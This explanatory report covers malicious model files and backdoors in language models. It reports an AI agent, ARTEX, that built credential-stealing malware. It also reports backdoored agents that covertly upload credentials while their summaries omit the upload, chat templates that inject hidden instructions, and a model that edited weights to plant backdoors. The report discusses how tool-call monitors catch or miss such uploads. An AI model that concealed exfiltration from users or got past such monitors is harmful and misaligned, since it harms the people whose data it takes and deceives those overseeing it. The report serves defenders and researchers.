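Keras, another widely used library, lets developers store code in a model through Lambda layers. Most layers in a Keras file consist of a name, settings and weights, and Keras supplies the code that does the calculation. A Lambda layer contains a Python function written by the developer, perhaps to rescale an image before the next layer. Older Keras files, in the HDF5 format, can contain this function in compiled form, and it can run when Keras rebuilds the model or when the model processes its first input. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI* (2026) identifies Lambda layers as a source of vulnerabilities. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode that rejects them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) counts Keras as a security-oriented option with safe mode on, but not with safe mode off or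 with the older files.

The two studies differ on SavedModel, the default format of Google's TensorFlow library. A SavedModel file contains a network of operations, called a graph, and the weights they use. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI* calls the format inherently more secure than pickle because it does not directly run arbitrary Python code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* classes it as insecure, and points out that TensorFlow's own developers also call it insecure for models from untrusted sources.

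Both assessments are reasonable. TensorFlow's operations include reading and writing files, so a malicious graph can do more than arithmetic, but it cannot call arbitrary functions. The danger seems theoretical so far. Kellas and colleagues say that SavedModel and ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, permit operations that an attacker could abuse in some settings, but they know of no real attacks.

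Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a model file format that would not let files run code when loaded. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the file layout. A short prefix gives the length of the header, which is written in JSON, a simple text format for structured data. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is raw numbers, which the loader copies into arrays of the listed shapes. The format has no way to name or call a function, so a file's author cannot use it to make the loader run code. A bug in the loader could still create a risk, but the loader's code is short and independent auditors have reviewed it.

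A safetensors file does not record how to combine its numbers into an answer. The loading library or Python files in the same repository must supply that information. A model whose weights are all in safetensors can therefore still run a stranger's code through `trust_remote_code`. Checking the format of the weights does not rule this out, because the code is in separate files.

| Format | What it holds | Can loading run code chosen by the author? |
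|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including many PyTorch files | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, unless a restricted loader blocks it |
| Older Keras files (HDF5) | Layers, weights and sometimes compiled Python functions | Yes, if there is a Lambda layer |
| Newer Keras files | Layers described in JSON, and weights | Not in safe mode, as a rule |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations, and weights | Only TensorFlow's own operations, some of which can use files |
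| ONNX | A graph of standard operations, and weights | Not arbitrary code, though some operations are open to abuse |
| Safetensors | Arrays of numbers and their descriptions | No |
| GGUF | Weights, settings and usually a chat template | Not Python code, but an attacker can poison the template |
| Python files beside the weights | Ordinary source code | Yes, if the user allows custom code |

### From loading the file to losing the data

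The malicious code has the permissions of the account that loaded the file, so it does not have to break into anything. The most valuable data it can reach is usually small, such as an access key, a string of characters that lets a program use a cloud service without anyone logging in. Operators often pass these keys to programs through environment variables, named settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts. This keeps the keys out of source code, but any code that runs inside the program can read them. The account's folders may also hold keys for logging in to other machines, saved tokens for model hubs, customers' records and the company's own models.

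The code then has to send the data it found to a machine outside the network. Firewalls usually restrict connections opened from outside more than those opened from inside, since programs constantly need to fetch updates and data. A machine that downloads models from a public hub must at least be able to connect to that hub. An access key is shorter than a line of text, so sending it takes a fraction of a second and adds almost nothing to the day's traffic. Trail of Bits demonstrated the whole sequence by altering the model from PyTorch's official tutorial. When the altered model was loaded, its code listed every file in the current folder and sent the files to a remote server.

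An attacker who wants continued access can have the code install a separate program that keeps running after the model has closed. The attacker can then return, explore the network and decide what to take. Deleting the model does not remove that program, and the owner also has to cancel any stolen keys and issue new ones.

Malicious code in a model file can steal data without a trigger phrase, even if nobody asks the model a question. If the attacker hasn't changed the weights, the model's answers stay correct, so the tests that researchers use on poisoned models won't detect the attack.

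The damage depends largely on what the code can access. If the same file runs in a container (an isolated environment for a single application) with no keys and no network connection, the code has little to steal and no way to send it out. It can do far more damage on a laptop with a decade of saved passwords. Many organisations are somewhere in between, because a server that hosts models for customers needs network access and at least a few credentials.

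### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues made the most complete count of pickle use on Hugging Face, covering repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They measured it ten times over about two years, ending in March 2025, when 16,661 repositories qualified. About 44.9% of these contained at least one pickle model, and 21% offered only pickle. The pickle-only group included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel together had more than 500 pickle-only models.

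Repositories with pickle models accounted for more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, but that number overstates the exposure. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also offered safetensors, which current loading software generally picks when it is available. The roughly 400 million monthly downloads from pickle-only repositories better indicate how often people had no alternative to pickle.

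*PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a rise in pickle downloads from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month over the two years to March 2025. This doesn't show that pickle's share of downloads grew, because the hub as a whole was also growing very fast. Over the same study, the number of repositories that met the 1,000-download threshold rose about sevenfold, from 2,296 to 16,661.

A newer count suggests that pickle is becoming less common among new models. Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Those repositories held 9,544 pickle files, about ten each. The 9.3% isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 45%, because that study covered popular repositories of any age and this one covered only new ones. The two figures could both be accurate if most developers now publish in safer formats while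 many older models remain in use. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month, and the publishers of pickle files included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

An organisation could now ban pickle for most new models with little effort. A ban would be harder to apply to older models that nobody has converted, especially specialised ones whose authors have moved on to other work.

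### Malicious models on public hubs

Attackers have used these methods on real hubs, but the number of people they have harmed is much less certain than the headlines suggest. Download counts include requests from automated systems, security researchers and servers that fetch the same model every time they restart, and they don't show whether anyone ran the code. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) bases its victim count on 2,428 downloads of five models, out of 3,273,389 public repositories scanned.

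The early cases look more like experiments than crimes. In 2024, researchers flagged suspicious models on Hugging Face, including one named goober2. It and many of the others seemed to come from KREONET, a South Korean research network, so *Some Models Pose Security Risk* suggests that security researchers may have made them. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious PyTorch models that the hub had not marked as unsafe. The one that investigators examined seemed to be a proof of concept.

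Hugging Face ran a service that converted pickle models to safetensors, a safer format, and it had to open the pickle files to do so. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* recounts how the security company HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model that let it impersonate the service's conversion bot. An attacker who did the same could have proposed changes to any repository that trusted the bot and replaced other people's models.

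By 2025 the harmful intent was clearer. Kellas and colleagues list payloads from malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that collected details of the computer, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, an outgoing connection that gives a stranger a command line on the machine. They cite a study that found the rate of malicious model uploads rose fivefold in one year. Some of that increase may be due to more people looking for such models.

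#### The campaign that Rapid7 analysed

Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, a security company's report last updated in July 2026, describes one such attack from start to finish. A suspicious account had uploaded several PyTorch files to Hugging Face. Loading one of them ran a command that downloaded a script. In the version that Rapid7 reconstructed, the script checked the computer's processor type, then downloaded and ran a Linux program from the same Hugging Face account. The program contacted a server that the attacker had hidden behind a commercial tunnelling service.

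The program at the other end was VShell, a tool for controlling computers remotely. Its makers intended it for authorised security tests, but criminals and suspected Chinese state-sponsored groups have also used it. Copies circulate widely, so its use here is not evidence of who was behind this account. The pickle only had to start the program, which then let the attacker issue commands and transfer files at will.

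The files could not have passed for working models for long. Two of them were 495 bytes each, enough for at most about 120 four-byte weights. Anyone who loaded one would have found no usable model and might have blamed a faulty upload, but the command would already have run. Rapid7 found that Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files. Rapid7 does not report how many downloads or victims there were.

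#### From pickle to Python scripts

Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. The most prominent cases of 2026 used ordinary Python files instead. Attackers may now find these easier to use than pickle because PyTorch's restricted loader is the default, but nobody has shown that this is why they changed their methods.

On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer found malware in one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face at the time. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word and published it under a similar name. A script in the repository downloaded a program that steals passwords from Windows computers. The repository had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed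 it, but downloading it did nothing unless the user also ran the script by hand. The attack relied on deceiving users rather than on any loading mechanism, and it did not target Linux or Mac users.

The malicious code in the fake Qwen2 models needed less help to run. Qwen2 is a family of open language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and developers often use a tiny version to check that a server works before loading a larger model. In September 2026 someone began publishing malicious imitations aimed at people who run models on servers with powerful graphics chips. Antipov (2026) reported in Russian at the end of October, in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, that the security company Pluto Security had found 31 of these repositories under seven accounts. If the user had switched on `trust_remote_code`, the malicious code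 ran before the program loaded the weights.

Instead of weights, the most popular repository contained a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's hardware and electricity to earn digital money. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it if it stopped, and removed any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, which would have allowed theft. A later variant could escape its container and take over the host server, so container isolation would not have been a complete defence.

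Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese platform ModelScope removed the accounts, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face's automatic checks had not detected the threat.

The 31 repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, of which 28,412 were of a single model. Antipov reports the investigators' warning that this is not the number of infected servers. The investigators saw nine machines, probably part of one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had noticed. They also estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Nine machines could hardly have earned that in six minutes, so there were probably other victims, unless the wallet had other income. The number of infected servers is likely to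 be more than nine and far below 32,000.

The investigators attribute the campaign to a Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, based on comments in the code, the location of the servers and the hours of activity. They have not identified the attacker.

#### An AI agent that stole its own keys

On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog reported the clearest, though least successful, example of theft through a model file. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings. A new account on Hugging Face had published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, but the files contained a program for stealing credentials and no real weights.

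The attacker had prepared several ways for the code to start. The configuration file pointed to malicious Python files, which would run if the user allowed custom code. Two pickle files contained the same payload, which would run if the user loaded them without PyTorch's restriction. The attacker also included a poisoned chat template. A user with an up-to-date PyTorch, the standard Transformers library and `trust_remote_code` switched off would have been safe from all of them.

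Once running, the code read the environment variables of its own process and of the container's first process, where operators tend to put an application's secrets. It looked for the token that a program uses to identify itself to Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers, and recorded details of the machine, its network routes and its graphics chips. Then it uploaded everything to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled. At a firewall, the upload would have looked like traffic between a model server and the site from which it gets its models. ThreatRoundup therefore advises companies to let such servers download from Hugging Face but to block them from writing to it.

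The code first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the machine that had created it. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent built for offensive security work, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent had tested the program on its own machine, and the program published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list. The leaked data showed that the agent was also operating a phishing server. JFrog has not found out who was directing the agent.

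Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model, which had no weights and which Hugging Face did not flag with a warning. Its code searched for the settings of particular databases and for a particular folder of models, so the attacker was probably targeting one company's platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were disguised as usable models, and the rest seem to have been for tests or for receiving stolen data. JFrog found no sign that any real victim's data had arrived.

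## Attacks that cross the line between weights and code

A model whose files contain only weights can steal credentials if it runs as an agent. An attacker can also make a model give wrong answers when a trigger appears, without changing its weights. Both attacks cross the line between backdoors that change answers and malicious code that attacks the computer. The fake Llama model that JFrog reported in November 2026 did not cross it, because it stole credentials with an ordinary program and its files contained no real weights.

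### Learned backdoors that run commands

An agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is text in an agreed format, such as a shell command or a request for a web page, and the software around the model carries it out. The model produces this text token by token, like any other output, so it can be trained to respond to a trigger with a tool call, just as it can be trained to respond by switching into French.

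Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could plant such a backdoor by poisoning only the pretraining text. They trained three Qwen3 models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text that included 0.1% poison. All later training used clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on instructions and command-line tasks, training on examples of safe answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The resulting agents answer requests with shell commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address, so the attacker could change the attack at any time by editing the script.

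The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation marks that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", the name of the company where several of them work. Users on that company's computers would supply this trigger themselves during normal work. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent produced the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs.

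| Model size | File path, within 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, within 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers emphasise the figures for 32 attempts, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a trigger that appears every day. An attacker who plants a rare string on one web page may get only one attempt, which would succeed less than 2% of the time even against the largest model. The rare string's successes were also concentrated on some of the prompts. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 1.8% would produce at least one success in 32 attempts on roughly 40% of prompts, but only 10.5%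 of prompts had one.

The researchers tested the two triggers on different tasks, so some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up software, where a command that downloads and runs a script would not look out of place. The researchers excluded such requests from the rare-string test.

Clean training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor much stronger. For the largest model, the file path worked within 32 attempts on an average of 30.2% of prompts straight after pretraining. This rose to 92.0% after instruction fine-tuning, and the two later stages barely changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent works. Once it learns the format, it can act on the association it already had.

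Ordinary testing would not have exposed these models. Without a trigger, they produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples, and models trained without poison never produced it. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for the clean version. The trigger worked equally well on file paths absent from the poisoned documents, so the models had learned a general pattern rather than memorizing specific paths.

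However, the attack needed 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as many as in the 250-document experiment. In a single training run with the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model produced the command within 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. In a run with twenty times as much poisoned data, the rate was only 0.8%, so both numbers are probably mostly noise. The researchers did not test the file-path trigger at these low rates, so it is unknown how many documents that more effective attack would need.

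Poisoned documents written as ordinary technical prose worked far better than ones that imitated conversations with an agent. With the imitated conversations, the file-path trigger reached only 3.2% in the largest model. A filter that looks for planted conversations would miss the more dangerous documents.

### A date as the trigger

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker much more control, covering the whole training process. The attacker fine-tunes an open model to work as an agent and then publishes it. The researchers made two training examples from each of about 9,000 software-engineering conversations written by a language model. One had a date before 2026 and was otherwise unchanged. The other had a 2026 date and an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker's storage.

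The trigger is the date, which an agent's software routinely passes to the model, so nobody has to plant it. It reaches every user at the same time. A company could be robbed on New Year's Day by an agent it had tested for months and found reliable.

The group built six poisoned versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights. All six made the upload on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and on no more than 0.6% of others. In 95% to 97% of cases, they made it alongside the tool call the user wanted, so the work still got done.

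When the models chose their most likely words, none of their replies mentioned the upload. Even when word choice was made much more random, fewer than 0.4% did. The original Qwen model, given the same upload in its conversation history, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies, so the omission came from training. This took no special effort, because each poisoned example reused the reply from the clean example, where there had been no upload to report. A user who reads the agent's summary but not its tool calls would not know about the upload.

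To find out how many poisoned examples the attack needs, the group trained the smaller model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. They counted the backdoor as planted if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage. But GPT-3.5 needed only 50 to 90 examples to learn to switch into German. A tool call with exact contents may be harder to learn than a change of language, though the two studies also used different models and training methods.

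Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. In one group of four runs that differed only in their random seed, the success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. All four finished with almost the same loss, so an attacker could not tell from the loss alone which had worked.

Clean examples kept the backdoor hidden without preventing it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful models made the upload on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. This narrowing is what we would expect from the loss formula. An attacker therefore needs about 1,000 poisoned conversations and at least as many clean ones, which a language model can write in an afternoon.

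#### Watching the tool calls

The model can only perform the upload through a tool call, which the agent's owner can inspect before it does any damage. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this in two stages. A small classifier with 66 million weights labels every tool call as safe, suspicious or critical. A larger language model then checks each critical call against the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies it. The owner doesn't need access to the agent's weights or training data.

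In a test on 10,007 shell commands, the monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate commands. The classifier alone also caught every upload but flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands, which would make an agent close to unusable. The second stage added about half a second per command on average.

The perfect score shows only that the monitor consistently detects one payload, because every malicious command in the test was the same upload to the same address, placed in thousands of different conversations. The result isn't trivial, since the classifier had not seen that upload in training. The false alarm rate is better evidence because the legitimate commands were varied. That rate was 1.73%, so an agent that runs 200 commands in a working day would be wrongly stopped three or four times.

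An upload of credentials to an unfamiliar address is also a fairly obvious thing to look for. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) designed a backdoor to blend in better. Like many agents, theirs has a memory of earlier conversations and can search the web. When a question contains a certain combination of ordinary words, such as the names of two streaming products, the agent looks up the user's name, location and contact details in its memory and sends them to the attacker's server in a request that resembles a web search. The server returns a relevant answer, worded to steer the conversation towards any personal details still missing.

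A monitor would have to decide whether a search request was warranted, and agents make such requests constantly. Pallakonda and colleagues did not test their monitor on anything similar. A list of permitted destinations might help more, because the data still has to reach a server the attacker controls. Hu and colleagues recommend such lists, along with isolated environments, minimal permissions and human approval for risky commands.

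### Chat templates

The chat template, which turns a conversation into the text that the model reads, runs on every request. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with conditions and loops. Models in formats other than GGUF usually have the template in a separate file, so they can be attacked through it too.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe how someone can use a template to produce what looks like a learned backdoor. Let T(m) be the text that the original template makes from a conversation m. The attacker chooses a trigger t and an instruction p, and replaces T with a template T′ such that:

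T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains t

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The model receives exactly the same text as before unless the trigger is present. When it is, the attacker's instruction appears where the operator's instructions normally go, a position that models learn in training to prioritize. The user doesn't see the instruction because the chat window shows the conversation, not the text built from it. Fogel's group call this a backdoor, although it doesn't change the weights. *BadTemplate (2026)* describes the same basic idea, with the hidden instruction inserted before the user's or operator's message.

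With a template, the attacker also doesn't need a rare trigger. The template detects the trigger by comparing strings, not through training, so a common phrase works as reliably as a rare one. The only uncertainty is whether the model follows the template's instructions.

Models usually follow an instruction hidden in an altered template when the trigger phrase activates it. Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. When the trigger phrase activated an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. Asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, one model answered "a doctor" instead of "a priest". In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker, and the models did so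 about 90% of the time when the link was visible. Neither the altered template nor the trigger phrase had much effect alone. Three of the models gave similar results when run in four different programs.

#### Templates in agents

The group then put altered templates into two popular open-source agents without changing the agents' own software. One was a shopping assistant that controls a web browser. The wording of an ordinary payment form triggered the attack, so the user set it off by buying something. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the user's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached a payment form, it sent nothing. The other agent writes software. When a developer asked it to prepare a web application for release, it added a link to the attacker's script without mentioning it in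 its explanation. The script would then run in the browser of anyone who opened the application.

Success rates varied more on larger sets of tasks. On one benchmark the attack worked in 60.9% of cases with a Mistral model and 68.9% with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, but in only 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often concentrated on the user's task or used up its token allowance before it finished reasoning, rather than refusing.

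Defences against instructions hidden in web pages and emails did little against this attack, because they examine material that the agent reads, and the template adds its instruction elsewhere. One defence cut the attack's success rate with the Mistral model from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

Templates have also caused a more conventional problem. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a template run Python code on the computer running the model. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. This does not stop the attack that Fogel's group describes, which uses only a template's normal ability to add text.

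Many people get GGUF files from volunteers, because developers often publish full-precision weights and leave others to make the smaller quantised versions. By April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files with only 3,130 different templates, few enough that people could realistically review them. Fogel's group also suggest comparing a template with the one the original developer published, but legitimate customisation would cause many false alarms. Hugging Face's automatic scans had not flagged the group's test models. When the researchers reported their findings, neither Hugging Face nor the makers of LM Studio, a popular program for running models at home, committed to a fix.

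### The GGUF campaigns of November 2026

Attackers were using the method within the year. On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, as Düzgün reported the next day. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total, and all were advertised as free of the original developer's restrictions.

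The account Mir2k published two of them, which accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each file contained a Windows program after the weights. A GGUF file starts with a list of where each array of weights begins and ends, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those parts, so anything after the last array has no effect on the model and the loader gives no warning. The safetensors loader, by contrast, rejects a file that contains more data than the header accounts for.

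Since no loader would ever run the hidden program, the attacker needed another way to start it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), Mir2k uploaded the models with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November, then replaced the templates on 26 November. Anyone who checked the templates before the replacement would have found nothing wrong. Afterward, the models began every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language of Windows. Running that line would extract the program from the model file and start it. The attack needed no trigger, but the user had to paste an unexplained command into a terminal.

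The program could read passwords saved in several browsers, look for cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes, and watch the screen and webcam. When the computer was idle, it mined cryptocurrency. Nobody knows how many people ran it.

The other account, timdedid, published three models with no hidden program. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", their templates added a false instruction telling any agent that could use PowerShell to download a script and run it out of sight. A phrase that common would be almost useless as a learned trigger. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

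Hugging Face quickly disabled the models, as Faisal (2026) reported on 28 November in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, confirmed this for all five repositories the next day through the hub's programming interface. Hugging Face appears to have made no public statement about the case or about whether it will check templates in future. Disabling a repository does not remove copies elsewhere. Cornelißen found that Ollama, another service for sharing local models, was still offering one of the timdedid files, with 173 downloads, on 29 November.

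### Malware hidden in the weight values

The Windows program in the Mir2k files was next to the weights, but malware can also be hidden inside the weights without being a backdoor. Düzgün traces this idea to EvilModel, a 2021 experiment that wrote malware into the lowest bits of a model's weights. A weight stored as a 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, and changing the last one or two makes no noticeable difference to the model's answers. With one spare byte in each weight, a model with a billion weights could carry a gigabyte of hidden data.

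The hidden data does nothing until a separate program collects the bits, puts them together and runs the result. The model is only a container, and if a computer already runs such a program, that program is a more serious problem than the model.

Malware hidden in the low digits of the weights survives conversion to safetensors, as a learned backdoor does, but quantisation destroys it by rounding those digits off. Either conversion would remove the program stored after the weights in the Mir2k files, because a converter copies only the arrays the file declares.

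### Loading code that changes the model

A malicious pickle file can attack the model instead of the computer. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* described this in June 2024 under the name Sleepy Pickle. The file contains a normal model and extra code. When the pickle machine runs the extra code, that code alters the model the program has just rebuilt in memory. It can overwrite some of the weights or replace the Python function that passes text to the model and returns the answer.

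In one demonstration, Trail of Bits slightly changed the weights of GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, to make it claim that drinking bleach cures flu. The change added less than 0.1% to the file's size. The code that applied it first checked the computer's time zone, so the attack could target users in one part of the world. The attack's trigger was therefore in ordinary code, although the false claim was in the weights.

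In a second demonstration, the replaced function recorded everything that users typed. When the application received a document containing a secret word, it returned all the recorded text as its answer. An attacker could therefore steal the text through ordinary use of the application. The malicious code never opens a connection of its own, so a firewall that blocks unexpected outgoing traffic would not stop the theft.

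The altered weights exist only in memory, so comparing the weights stored in the file with the originals will show no difference. A scanner can still look for the additional code in the file. But the code can also be in a different file, because any pickle that the same program loads can alter a model already in memory. A company that keeps its models in safetensors could therefore be exposed if the program that loads them also reads a dataset from a pickle.

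Trail of Bits argues that this approach suits attackers because the model is more predictable than the computer running it. Malicious code may end up in a container with no network connection, where it can't send stolen files out, but it can change the model's answers wherever the model runs.

### Backdoors in the computation graph

Formats such as ONNX and SavedModel store a model's calculation as a graph of operations, so anyone who can edit the file can add operations. These operations might check for a trigger and change the result if it is present, without changing the weights.

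Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor in a model's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks (2022)* points out that a new owner who discards the weights and trains again from scratch removes any backdoor in the weights but keeps the architecture, along with any backdoor in it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning (2025)* cites an experiment with image classifiers in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained the model on clean pictures. The architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary BadNets backdoor worked less than 2% of the time.

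In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) applied the idea to two small language models in ONNX format. When their additions detected a trigger phrase, they adjusted the model's internal activity to suppress refusals. Before the change, neither model complied with any of the harmful requests in the test. Afterwards, with the trigger, Microsoft's Phi-3 complied with 62% and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 70%. Answers took only 1.2% longer. Schulz and colleagues did not test whether this backdoor would survive further training of a language model, though they think it plausible given the results with image models.

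These operations are arithmetic and logic, so they cannot read a password file. They are part of the model's files, but they have the same effect as a learned backdoor. Checking only the weights will miss them, and Schulz's group advise checking the graph too. Safetensors files contain no graph. Loading the weights from a tampered ONNX model with a library's standard code would not carry over the backdoor. If a model comes with its own Python files, the calculation is in those files, and an attacker could tamper with it there.

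### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also put a backdoor in the weights without poisoned training. *BadEdit (2024)* adapted a technique for correcting individual facts in a language model, which treats parts of the network as a store of associations and changes a few of them directly. *BadEdit* adds an association between a trigger and the attacker's output. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models (2026)*, this takes only about 15 samples.

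Clean fine-tuning does not always remove backdoors from poisoned data. It strengthened the file-path backdoor in the largest model that Hu's group trained. The same survey is therefore too general when it says that fine-tuning easily overwrites these backdoors, giving attackers one reason to edit the weights instead.

A language model can now do the editing itself. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five language models the weights of a small neural network and a plain English description of the backdoor they wanted. The models had no training examples and could not run the network or use the usual mathematics of training to find out which weights to change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra backdoored all three networks in the study, each with an attack success rate of 100%. The other four models succeeded with the simplest network, which recognises handwritten digits, but none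 succeeded with all three.

Some of the edits were tiny. Changing six numbers was enough for the digit network. GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total, in a half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic. Accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. Planting the same backdoor by poisoned fine-tuning changed nearly every weight and lowered accuracy slightly more.

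These are small networks that choose between four or ten categories, and making one output "sports" whenever the input contains a certain word is much simpler than making an agent steal credentials. Wang and colleagues mention the Lazarus method, which changes a few inactive parts of a language model so that an agent takes harmful actions when a trigger appears. However, Lazarus relies on specialised analysis of the model rather than an instruction in plain English. In every case, the attacker must be able to alter the weights before the victim gets them, for example by publishing an edited copy of an open model.

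A backdoor edited directly into a model's weights behaves like one from poisoned data, but there are no poisoned documents to find. Even a complete and accurate copy of the original developer's training data would not reveal it.

### Where an attack is and what it does

These cases show that the location of an attack and its effect are separate questions. The table places each case by both.

| Where the attack is | Changes the model's answers | Makes an agent act | Runs its own code on the computer |
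|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, after poisoned training | Gibberish and language switching | The command planted by Hu and colleagues; the upload in *SilentCall*; the disguised search of Zhang and Pei | No |
| Weights, after direct editing | *BadEdit*; the edits by GPT-6 Astra | Lazarus | No |
| Chat template | Wrong facts and planted links in the tests by Fogel and colleagues | Their theft of card details; the timdedid models | Only through a flaw in the software |
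| Computation graph | *ShadowLogic* | Possible in principle, because an agent acts on the model's output | No, though some formats allow access to files |
| Pickle or Python code | The false medical advice in Sleepy Pickle | Possible in principle, because the code can change the model | The credential stealers and miners found on Hugging Face |
| Data that the model does not need | No | No | The Mir2k program and EvilModel, once something else starts them |

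The Mir2k attack needs two rows, because the template produces the command and the data after the weights contains the program. A repair has to address both parts. Cleaning only the template would leave the malware on the disk, and if only the malware were removed, the template would still produce the instruction to run a strange command.

The effect of an attack reveals little about its cause. If an access key is stolen from a computer that runs an agent, the thief may have used malicious code, an altered template or a backdoor in the weights. Investigators can start with the log of the agent's tool calls. If the log shows the key being uploaded, the upload came through the model's output; otherwise, it probably came from code running beside the model.

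## How model-file scanners and safe loaders work

A model-file Trojan does nothing until a computer follows the instructions in the file, so defenders can use a file scanner to inspect those instructions first. A safe loader opens the file but refuses to call functions that a legitimate model should not need.

### Reading a pickle without running it

A static scan examines a file without executing any part of it. For a pickle, it has five steps:

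1. The scanner identifies the format. File extensions are unreliable, so it looks at the contents, opens any archive and finds the pickles inside.
2. It disassembles each pickle, which means translating the stored bytes into a readable list of instructions. Python includes a module for this, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how the hub uses it to read uploads without running them.
3. It collects the name of every function and class that the instructions would import.
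4. It compares these names with a list of forbidden functions, a list of permitted ones, or both.
5. It gives a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe".

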